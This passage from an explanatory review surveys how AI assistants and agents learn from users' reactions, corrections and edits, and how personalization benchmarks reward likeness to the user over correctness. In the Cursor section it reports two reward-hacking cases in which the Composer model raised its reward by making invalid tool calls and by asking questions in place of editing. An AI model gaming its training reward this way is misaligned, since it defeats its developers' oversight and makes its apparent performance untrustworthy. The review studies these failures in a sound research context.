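where R̂ is the sum of the learned rewards over a demonstration. If the better demonstrations get further in a game, the function can learn that further is better. The agent then trains on that function and may get further than any demonstration did.

T-REX, given 12 demonstrations per game ranked by their true scores, beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but scored nothing in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, it learned to rate long games above winning ones.

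The researchers then replaced the true rankings with the judgments of online workers, who agreed with the true order for 63–88% of the pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. However, each pair got six labels and the researchers used the most common one, so one worker's mistake could easily be outvoted. If our programmer ranked her own queries, she would put the joined strings first, and T-REX would learn to reward them.

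A reward from the task can overrule bad advice. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each comment of "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. If C is the probability that a comment is correct, and an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" comments, the probability that it is a best action is

```
C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)
```

The agent also learns a policy from the task's own reward, and multiplies the probabilities from the two sources.

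Suppose C is 0.8 and the programmer has marked the joined string "right" three times. Her comments then give odds of 64 to 1 in its favor (0.8/0.2, cubed). The task reward penalizes queries that let an attacker in, and from this the agent has learned to favor the prepared statement by 99 to 1. Multiplying the two gives the prepared statement a probability of 61%, so the agent still favors it. After five such comments, the odds from her feedback reach 1,024 to 1, and the probability of the joined string rises to 91%.

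The agent would need more evidence from the task to switch its choice again. The formula counts each comment as separate evidence, although all five come from the same false belief. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that random errors alter the feedback before it reaches the agent.

They tested the method with a simulated trainer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the trainer commented on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, the agent did better in both games than one without a trainer. When the trainer commented on every action but was right only 55% of the time, the advice made almost no difference. Under those conditions, agents using three other ways of learning from feedback did worse in Pac-Man than an agent with no trainer.

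### Robots that people correct by taking over

In recent robot studies, a person often watches the robot work and takes control when something goes wrong. The robot gets both a sign of trouble and an example of what to do instead, much as an assistant does when a user edits its draft.

People's corrections aren't always good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in three tasks, for 24 training runs in all. They compared each correction with the actions of a robot that had already learned the task. The corrections were worse than both that robot's actions and demonstrations that people gave from scratch. People also sometimes steered the robot they were supervising toward a different solution, such as grasping an object from the left when it was learning to grasp from the right.

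The participants stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, not after each poor action. If users of assistants behave the same way, leaving a draft alone may mean only that the work is still moving. A joined string doesn't hold up our programmer's work, for example, so she has no reason to step in.

Imitating an operator's corrections can make a robot worse. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on eight tasks, including hanging a decorative knot on a small hook. A robot that only imitated its operator did well at first, but its success rate at hanging the knot fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. A robot that also learned from a reward for finishing the task reached 100% after an hour.

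The researchers' method, SiLRI, decides how closely to follow the operator in each situation s. It tries to keep the robot's action within a certain distance of the operator's average action:

```
‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s)
```

π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the operator's average action, and σ(s) measures how much the operator's actions vary. κ is a constant. Where the operator hesitates or tries different things, σ is large and the robot can follow the task reward instead. Where the operator always does the same thing, σ is small, and the penalty for departing from it grows until the robot complies.

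This makes sense if people are consistent when they know what they're doing. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a block into place. SiLRI held a success rate of about 74% across the two, while the imitating robot averaged 63% and varied much more. But a consistent mistake also has a small σ. Our programmer joins strings every time, so a method like this would follow her most closely on that mistake.

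Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus for the actions a person takes during a correction, which encourages the robot to explore them, but has it imitate those actions only weakly. It also keeps a separate estimate of value based on the task reward alone. Without that separation, the bonus would spread back to earlier steps, and the robot would learn to value the mistakes that made someone step in. As corrections become rarer, the bonus loses influence and the task reward becomes the main influence on what the robot learns.

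In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation with the task reward never finished the task. When the task was pouring coffee beans into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of ten attempts and the other method in 30%. Evidently, a task reward isn't enough by itself, and the weight given to the corrections also matters.

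### From trainers to users

A user's reactions to an assistant depend on what she expects from it, as the dog trainers' reactions did, so she may react differently to the same draft in the tenth week than in the first. Her reactions may not change in the same direction as the trainers', though. The trainers became stricter, whereas programmers who used Amazon's coding assistant kept more of its code from one task to the next. This may be because the programmers wanted to get on with their work, while the trainers only had to judge.

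Trainers also usually knew the goal. Knox and Stone explained the score to their trainers, and the trainers in Sophie's kitchen all knew what a finished cake required. Our programmer, however, is teaching her assistant a task she partly misunderstands.

But the biggest difference is that many of these agents could learn from a true task score. The robot in Zhao and colleagues' study could learn to do better than its operator's clumsy corrections because it was scored on whether the knot hung on the hook. Emails have no such score. Code has tests, but our programmer's tests don't catch her mistake, and neither would the scores in OpenClaw-RL, which trains an assistant on its user's replies.

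## What happens when an assistant keeps learning from reactions for weeks?

The robots in the last section trained for minutes or hours, and the tests of OpenClaw-RL were short too. A personal assistant may learn from the same person for months. Each round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed, so a wrong lesson can affect the work that the assistant learns from next.

Sirisilp Kongsilp studied this question in *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) by running 127 simulations of small agents that work by day and train at night. The longest covered a simulated year.

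### An agent that trains every night

Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model small enough for a phone, with a LoRA adapter. The agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated store with 1,000 products. Each day went like this:

1. The agent works on 30 shopping requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. It searches and clicks until it buys something or reaches the limit of 15 steps.
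2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt, or says nothing.
3. A judge decides which attempts the agent should learn from. If the judge rejects an attempt, the agent tries once more with the user's comment as a hint, and a retry that the judge accepts also becomes a lesson.
4. At night, the software trains the adapter on the new lessons and the most recent old ones.
5. In the morning, the agent takes an exam on 50 requests that it never trains on. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests.

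The first experiment compared different judges, with five runs each:

| Who picks the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent itself | 27 |
| The agent itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

Agents that judged their own work learned quickly at first. They averaged 55 on day 7, close to the 62 reached by agents trained on true outcomes, but then all of them declined, even those that heard the user's reaction. When Kongsilp let five agents that heard the reaction continue for a year, they peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. An agent trained on true outcomes ended its year at 61. Kongsilp also tried adapters designed to protect earlier learning, but agents using them declined too.

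The scores mostly measure one simple skill, completing a purchase. Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases scored 67 on average, for a total of about 13 (0.19 × 67). After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of tasks, but its purchases scored only 63 on average, for a total of about 62. The agent had learned to complete purchases but had not become better at choosing products. A handful of lessons can teach or undo a skill this simple, but subtler skills may behave differently.

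All the agents got retries except those trained on true outcomes, so some of the gap between judges may come from the retries rather than the choice of judge.

### Telling thanks from approval

Kongsilp next gave the job of judging to a second small model that reads the user's reaction. This reader sees the request and what the user did and said next, but not the agent's work. It never trains during a run, so the agent cannot change how it grades. It answers yes, no or unclear, and the agent learns only from a yes. Kongsilp built three versions:

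| Reader | How it decides | Simulated users | Scores of the five runs on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Scores the reaction, based on satisfaction labels from real chats | Say one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Version 2 | Scores the reaction, based on a larger model's labels that include polite and sarcastic replies | React more like real people | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
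| Version 3 | First asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if so | The same as for version 2 | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

The three failed runs with version 2 collapsed after the first night. In one case, the agent had bought no loafers, and the user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. Version 2 gave this the top score with 92% confidence, so the agent trained on a failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Each of the three agents had learned from one to three polite goodbyes like this one.

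Version 3 labeled only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. The test somewhat favored version 3, because Kongsilp had built it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labeling guide included an example almost identical to the reply about the loafers.

For two weeks, the four successful agents with version 3 stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. They then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, no better than agents that judged themselves. Their lessons were still mostly correct, with 2–10% failures, but they got about two a day, while the agents trained on true outcomes got 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline. Agents with version 1 had learned from even fewer and kept their gains, though Kongsilp followed them for only two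 weeks. Limiting an agent trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day would help show whether it did.

Early mistakes did the most damage. Across all three versions, seven of the 20 agents learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

One reason is that a judge lets in a larger share of failures when the agent fails more often. Suppose a judge accepts half of all successful attempts and 5% of failed ones. Out of 100 attempts:

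| Successful attempts | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures as a share of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.9 | 83% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. A new agent that succeeds 20% of the time has few good lessons to outweigh a bad one. If the bad lesson lowers its success rate to 2%, most of its later lessons will be failures too, and it may never recover. This also makes one of Kongsilp's main results harder to interpret. Across 97 runs, agents with a larger share of failures among their lessons scored lower on day 14 (a rank correlation of −0.81), but as Kongsilp points out, a collapsed agent has only failures to learn from.

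### When the user can't see the result

The users in WebShop always knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and version 3 of the reader judged how the customers ended each conversation.

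In one conversation, a customer asked an agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it warmly and left. The reader scored this as a perfect result with 99% confidence. It had classified the customer's reaction correctly, because the thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures.

The larger of the two models in this experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, practised on airline and retail customers for 30 days. Kongsilp also tested it on telecom customers, whom it never practised with. These are the shares of exam tasks it completed before and after:

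| Who picks the lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| The reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

Even correct lessons lowered the overall score, perhaps because about three quarters of them came from airline tasks. Kongsilp did only three runs of each kind and did not run an untrained agent for comparison. Changes of less than about 10 points could be chance. The clearest difference is on airline tasks, where the agents that learned from customers' thanks lost nearly all their ability.

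Our programmer is in the same position as these customers. Version 3 of the reader helps when users hide their dissatisfaction, but she is sincerely satisfied with her joined string, so even a model that read her reactions perfectly would approve the unsafe query.

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that systems should keep learning after release, because one that receives a reward but waits for people to update it will keep performing below its potential. Kongsilp's year-long run on true outcomes supports this for WebShop, but the argument depends on having a reward that measures success. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gets one by checking the database after each task and telling the agent whether the final state is correct, though the agent's weights stay frozen. Outside a simulation, that feedback would have to come from something like a later test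 or an expert's review.

Kongsilp's results come from models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may judge themselves better. All the users were simulated. They misled the agent because they were polite or couldn't see the result, and none taught it a bad habit of their own.

Kongsilp suggests that future systems could learn from what people do instead of what they say. If a shopper politely gave up, the system would then count that as no purchase, and a returned product could reveal a fault the buyer hadn't seen at first. Cursor already trains its models on what its users do, on a much larger scale.

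### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor pools the reactions of many programmers for training. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the coding app became Grok Build in November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported. The company published its main accounts of this training under the name Cursor.

Its earlier system, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

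```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best if it shows only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the code is correct. Earlier we supposed that a programmer who misunderstands SQL injection accepts 40% of correct queries and 95% of wrong ones. The expected reward is then 0.15 for showing her a prepared statement and 0.70 for showing her a joined string. If she accepted fewer than a quarter of the prepared statements, the model's expected reward would be higher for showing nothing than for showing the safe query.

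The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers worked about as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected, as with the filter that Al Awad and colleagues built.

### A new Composer every five hours

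Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the new version for any decline, and releases it. The speed matters because training works best on data from the model's current version. With older data, the researchers say, the model is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

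In a test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and the delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but they come from real work. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better sign of quality than whether someone accepts it, because a programmer who finds a bug the next day may remove the edit. But a flaw that nobody notices, such as a joined string, can stay for years.

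Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better.

In the first case, Composer learned to make invalid calls to its tools, such as the one that reads files. The training system threw away any example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing by making one on a task it was likely to fail. The researchers fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

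In the second case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The researchers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

### Do real users expose cheating?

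Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when it learns from real users. In a simulation, cheating just raises its score, but people who need to finish their work are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

Users notice some failures, such as an agent that keeps asking questions when they want code, but their annoyance helps only if the reward reflects it. Both of Composer's tricks worked even with real users present because the reward left something out, and the researchers credit monitoring for catching the second. Simulated training can reveal cheating too. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor used automated monitoring tools to find reward hacking in artificial tasks for Composer 2.5.

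Users are much less help with failures they can't see. If Composer writes a joined string that works, the programmer keeps it and doesn't complain, so it would register as a success on both measures that improved in the test. A higher reward therefore means a better model only where users' behavior matches what they would want on reflection.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on tasks that last for hours, because users will judge finished results instead of single edits. This may make visible failures easier to learn from, but it would not help with a security flaw that users can't see in either an edit or the finished result.

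The plan to tailor Composer to particular organizations could make shared mistakes more influential. Specializing makes sense because a company may have its own libraries and conventions. But a false belief that is rare among all users can easily pass the 35% threshold from our earlier example within one firm. In a firm with 20 programmers, eight who hold the belief are enough.

### Training on the code people leave behind

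*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent Cloud, 2026) takes the idea of learning from users' finished work further. When a programmer's editor requests a suggestion, the software records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the text between those two parts until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The final text becomes the training target, whether the programmer wrote it, edited a suggestion or accepted one as it was.

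A language model then cuts this text down to the length of a single suggestion. Another check removes samples with invalid syntax, inconsistent variables, passwords or malicious patterns. The researchers also use fewer samples that a language model rates as very unlikely, so that the assistant doesn't learn one person's quirks.

Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's own programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with the old one. The improvement outside the company suggests that the model did more than learn the habits of Tencent's staff.

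Like Misra and colleagues, Dong and colleagues trust users' edits because users have a stake in the result. The Echo team gives little weight to standard programming tests, arguing that they don't reflect the messy demands of real projects. That is a reasonable complaint, but discounting the tests leaves the acceptance rate as the main evidence of success. A higher rate could mean that the code is better, or that it looks more like what programmers would have written anyway.

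Their filters would probably let our programmer's joined string through, because its syntax is valid, it contains no password, it isn't malicious in itself, and it is too common to be surprising. The filter for surprising code removes odd habits more readily than widespread ones, and may remove an expert's unusual but correct solution. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code people leave behind may be a temporary "compromise" and want a better automatic check of its quality.

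### Suggestions, habits and training data

Echo also shows how a model's output can return to it as training data. By the end of the study, the model was writing 38.3% of the code in users' sessions, so some of the users' final code must have come from the model. If suggestions also change how people write on their own, the user and the assistant may gradually adapt to each other.

Suppose a streaming service wrongly infers that someone likes only science fiction and stops offering anything else. Whatever she watches will then seem to confirm the mistake. Ontañón and Zhu (2021) call this a *self-reinforcing loop* in *The Personalization Paradox*. They also describe the opposite problem, a *moving target*, in which watching so much science fiction makes her want documentaries, and the service's model of her becomes outdated. Their own exercise app always gave users several options so that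 people could show a preference the system hadn't predicted.

Some tools have a loop like this by design. *Promptile* (2026) describes a program that suggests pieces of a user's old prompts. If the user keeps rewriting a piece, the program saves the new version and offers it first in similar situations. Our programmer could write "use a plain string" in a few prompts and soon only have to click on it.

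Echo and Composer show that people's reactions do become training data. This data can also train models used well beyond the product that collected it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the general-purpose model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between programmers and agents.

The evidence that suggestions change people's lasting habits is weaker. The strongest concerns spoken vocabulary, which is easier to change than how one works. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common soon after its release, and the analysis attributes the rise to ChatGPT. A second analysis found the same trend in unscripted podcasts, where speakers presumably had no assistant choosing their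 words.

Other studies show that AI assistance changes the text it is used on. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), the more often an AI suggested a topic, the more often the topic appeared in people's final text. Part of this correlation may exist because the AI suggested topics that people had already begun to write about. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models edited people's essays, they changed the arguments as well as the style, and roughly doubled the use of emotional language. The paper suggests that repeated exposure to suggestions may amplify such changes, but this is conjecture, because an experiment on edited essays can't show how people will write their next essay alone.

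Some evidence points the other way. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, programmers accepted suggested comments that were close to what they already meant to write. Those suggestions saved typing and probably changed little about what the programmers wrote. The study was small, but it shows why similarity between a user and an assistant isn't enough to tell which of them influenced the other.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) gives a mathematical model of this mutual influence for writing style. We can adapt a simplified version to our programmer. Let p be the share of her queries that are joined strings, and q the share of the assistant's. In each round, she moves part of the way toward the assistant, and the assistant then moves part of the way toward her:

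```
p_new = (1 − α) · p + α · q
q_new = β · q + (1 − β) · p_new
```

A larger α means that suggestions change her habits faster. A smaller β means that the assistant learns from her faster. Suppose she starts by joining strings 95% of the time and the assistant starts at 10%. After many rounds, they end up here:

| Situation | α | β | Her joined strings | The assistant's joined strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
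| Only she adapts | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Both adapt | 0.1 | 0.8 | 65% | 65% |
| Only the assistant adapts | 0 | 0.8 | 95% | 95% |

An assistant that doesn't learn from its user could gradually teach her the safe method, but one that does ends up repeating part or all of her mistake. Once it writes queries the way she would, she also has less reason to edit them, so the log contains fewer signs that anything is wrong.

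The original model also lets a personalized assistant learn partly from other people. Suppose those people join strings in 10% of their queries and don't change. In our simplified version, both the programmer and her assistant eventually reach 10% too, as long as suggestions affect her habits at all. If they don't (α = 0), she stays at 95% and the assistant settles between 10% and 95%.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on α, which the studies above don't measure for methods of work like building a query. None of them follows one person and one assistant long enough to show whether a mistake passes back and forth between them. Our programmer might plausibly become more confident in joined strings because the assistant agrees with her, or never see the safe method again, but both are conjectures. Researchers could test them by giving some programmers an assistant that adapts to them and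 others one that doesn't, then having both groups write queries without help a few months later.

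## Do personalization benchmarks measure good work or likeness to the user?

Researchers compare personalized assistants using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of these rules reward an answer for matching what the user wrote, chose or asked for. Under such a rule, an assistant that has learned to write queries like our programmer's gets a higher score for repeating her mistake than for writing a correct query.

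### Predicting what the user wrote

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from records of what real people had written and chosen. Each test case has an input, a target output and a profile of the user's earlier inputs and outputs. In the headline task, for example, the input is a news article, and the profile contains the same journalist's earlier articles with their headlines. The system finds the most relevant of these earlier articles and adds them, with their headlines, to the model's input. The model then writes a headline, which the benchmark compares with the one the journalist used.

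LaMP has seven tasks, and none of them has a single right answer apart from what the user did. But most of them have some outside standard that an answer could break:

| Task | Target | Standard apart from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two papers a researcher cited | The paper she cited | One paper may be more relevant |
| Choose one of 15 tags for a film | The tag she gave it | A tag can misdescribe the film |
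| Predict a star rating from a product review | The stars she gave | None |
| Write a headline, a research paper's title or an email's subject line (three tasks) | The one she wrote | It has to be true to the text below it |
| Put a reworded tweet back into the user's style | Her original tweet | It has to keep the meaning |

The scores use only the middle column. For the first three tasks, they count correct predictions or measure how many stars the model was off by. For the writing tasks, they use ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share. A common version of ROUGE-1 works like this:

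```
precision = shared words / words in the model's text
recall    = shared words / words in the user's text
ROUGE-1   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

ROUGE-L does the same with the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps.

Suppose our programmer once wrote to a colleague, "Joined strings are safe on the login page." This is false, but it is the target. Three assistants try to predict her sentence:

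| Assistant's sentence | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined strings are safe on our login page | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Joined strings are unsafe on our login page | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Use a prepared statement for the login page | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |

The false sentence scores highest, and the most useful one scores lowest. ROUGE-L gives the same three scores. Writing "our" instead of "the" lowers the score as much as writing "unsafe" instead of "safe". Edit cost likewise counts a changed dose the same as any other changed word.

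A user's one-off slips do little harm here, because a model can't predict them from her profile. But the benchmark rewards a model for learning the mistakes she makes consistently. If the programmer wrongly writes "safe" in more than half of such sentences, a model that always writes "safe" will outscore one that always writes "unsafe".

Copying users' errors may not often raise a model's score on LaMP. The benchmark's headlines and paper titles come from published work, where text that resembles the author's is usually accurate too. Its tweets, emails and product reviews were checked less. LaMP doesn't label users' errors, so its scores can't show how much of a model's improvement came from copying them.

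Some of the improvement from personalization doesn't come from the user's own data. When Salemi and colleagues trained a small model to write email subject lines, it scored 0.379 on ROUGE-1 without any examples in its input. Adding a random email from the whole collection raised the score to 0.473, and adding well-chosen emails by the same user raised it to 0.587. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from seeing what anyone's subject lines looked like.

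*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to longer texts. A model completes an email, writes a paper's abstract from its title and some keywords, writes a product review from a rating and a summary, or expands the summary of a Reddit post. The stated goal is to make the output as similar as possible to the text the user is expected to write. In the abstract task, the model never sees the paper's results, so it may have to invent them, and an invented result can score well if it uses the right words.

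When the models were given examples of the user's writing, Llama 2's ROUGE-L score for emails rose from 0.111 to 0.299, while GPT-3.5's score for Reddit posts fell from 0.140 to 0.137. Kumar and colleagues also used METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and other forms of the same word. This helps an assistant's score when it rewords the user's idea, but not when it corrects the idea.

Both benchmarks' creators have doubts about these measures. Salemi and colleagues note that ROUGE ignores who the user is and may not suit personalized text. They worry that it is too impersonal, not that it is too forgiving of mistakes. Kumar and colleagues admit that the measures can't fully capture long or personal writing, but defend them as widely known and consistent. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) and *Less Is Personal* (2026) both still use the original scores to test new methods on six of LaMP's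 tasks.

### What later benchmarks reward

Some newer benchmarks don't compare an answer with the user's own text. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether a chatbot respects a preference that came up earlier. For example, a user might say that she doesn't like jazz, talk about other things for a while, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a preference and a question whose typical answer would go against it. Each pair comes in three versions, in which the user states the preference directly, reveals it through her choices, or reveals it in passing.

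A language model then judges, yes or no, whether the answer violates the preference, whether it acknowledges the preference, whether it makes up a preference, and whether it is helpful. None of these four questions is about whether the answer is true, so a tour that avoids jazz but lists places that closed years ago could pass.

PrefEval's rules also penalize an assistant that openly disagrees. Suppose the programmer has said that she prefers joined strings, and the assistant replies, "I know you prefer joined strings, but this page needs a prepared statement." This would count as an "inconsistency violation", because the answer acknowledges her preference and then goes against it. The benchmark itself covers everyday topics such as travel and shopping, where the user is usually the best judge, but a developer who used the same rules for code would train the assistant to give in.

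In the original tests, most models followed a user's preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Adding a one-sentence reminder to consider the preference raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate from 7% to 91% on questions about restaurants. These models are old now, and the result reflects their attention more than their judgment.

Edit cost, which Gao and colleagues measured with a simulated user who had only style preferences, also rewards fit alone.

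*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on what people do in apps. It has 150 synthetic users, each with 12 weeks of records about clothing, food, housing and travel, modeled on anonymized data from a real service. For each of 300 requests, a language model first identifies which records should affect the answer. A judge then gives the answer two scores from 1 to 5. *Coverage* measures whether the answer takes the user's relevant needs and records into account, and *depth* measures whether it turns them into specific advice.

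The best of 19 models averaged 3.90 when given a user's full records and 4.07 when given only the relevant ones. Neither score measures whether the advice is good. If a user's records show that she orders dinner at midnight and then sleeps badly, an answer can still score well by recommending restaurants that stay open late.

Of these newer designs, only *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) scores the work itself. It combines 11 existing datasets, including legal documents, research ideas and creative writing. A simulated user comments on an assistant's answers to four fifths of the tasks, and the assistant stores these comments. The researchers then test the assistant on the remaining fifth, using each dataset's own measures. None of the three specialized memory systems they tried consistently beat a simple search through the old conversations.

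However, MemoryBench's simulated users are unusually well informed. For most tasks, the language model that plays the user can see the reference answer or the criteria for a good one. In some other tasks, a fixed rule gives a correct answer a satisfaction score of 9 and a wrong one a 3. None of these users is like our programmer, who tends to approve of unsafe queries, so MemoryBench tests whether an assistant can learn from good feedback but not what happens when the feedback is bad.

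| Benchmark | Fit to the user | Correctness | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP, LongLaMP | Match with what the user wrote or chose | Not scored | None |
| PrefEval | Respect for a preference | Not scored | None |
| Edit cost | How little a simulated user changes | Not scored | None |
| LUNAR | Use of the user's records | Not scored | None |
| MemoryBench | Not scored separately | Scored on new tasks | Indirect, through reference answers |

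### When fitting the user makes answers wrong

Scoring only how well answers fit the user would matter less if an assistant could adapt to its user without losing accuracy. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with the PERG benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They took multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and common sense, whose answers don't depend on who is asking. To these they added a preference about how to answer, such as for short explanations or practical examples.

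Their main measure is the *breakage rate*. Among the questions that a model gets right without the preference, it is the share that the model gets wrong with it:

```
breakage rate = 1 − (right both with and without the preference)
                    / (right without the preference)
```

The definition resembles the one that Sun and colleagues used for PFQABench, but here the model sees a preference instead of a chat history.

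| Model | Breakage rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% |

The damage depended on both the question and the preference. On the questions about misconceptions, which are short, requests for background or practical examples did more harm than requests for brevity. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity, though only about presentation, could make the model skip a step and reach the wrong answer.

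The breakage rate counts answers that went from right to wrong but ignores those that went from wrong to right, so a rate of 5% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 5%. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt can also change a few answers, so some of the breakage may not come from the preference's content. Larger models generally did better, and even GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so the rate for a new assistant may be lower.

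PERG scores preference-following and correctness separately, so researchers can see when a model has traded one for the other. Okite and colleagues also suggest a remedy, Pref-Aligner, which answers the question before adapting the answer to the user. But PERG's users have no mistaken preferences, so although it shows that personalization can cause errors, it doesn't test whether the assistant would copy errors from its user.

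Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, try to build the separation into a model judge. The judge first lists what any good answer to the question needs, such as being true and complete. It then uses the user's preferences to decide which of these points matter most to her. One rule is that a good fit must never excuse a factual error. This is the right rule for our programmer's case, since a judge that followed it would mark down the joined string however much she likes it.

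The researchers tested their judge on 200 PrefEval questions, where it picked the best of four answers 92–98% of the time. But the four answers differ in whether they suit the user, so the test doesn't show how well the judge detects factual errors. The judge also has no answer key, so it can enforce the rule only for errors that the model itself recognizes.

### Preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can also apply a real preference where it doesn't belong. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that follows the preference recommends fast tracks. PrefEval can't reveal this problem, because following the preference is correct in all of its questions.

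The researchers built a benchmark called RPEval, in which a model has to decide how a preference should affect a request. It can ignore the preference, let it influence the answer, or treat it as a requirement. Here is how often people and models chose correctly when they saw one preference at a time:

| | Should ignore it | Should let it influence the answer | Should treat it as a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
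| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models were much worse than people at ignoring a preference that didn't apply, even though the prompt told them to check. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and the models did so 2–6% of the time.

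Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, perhaps because they attend more to everything in their input. The table only partly supports this, since GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 but the smallest model did worst. Four models are also too few to establish a trend, and newer ones may behave differently.

This matters for inherited mistakes because many of them are good habits applied in the wrong place. Joining strings is fine in a script that our programmer runs once on her own laptop. An assistant that learned to join strings only there has picked up a harmless preference, but one that also does it on the login page has inherited a mistake. A benchmark that tests only cases where the preference applies would give both assistants the same score.

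### Likeness is hard to measure too

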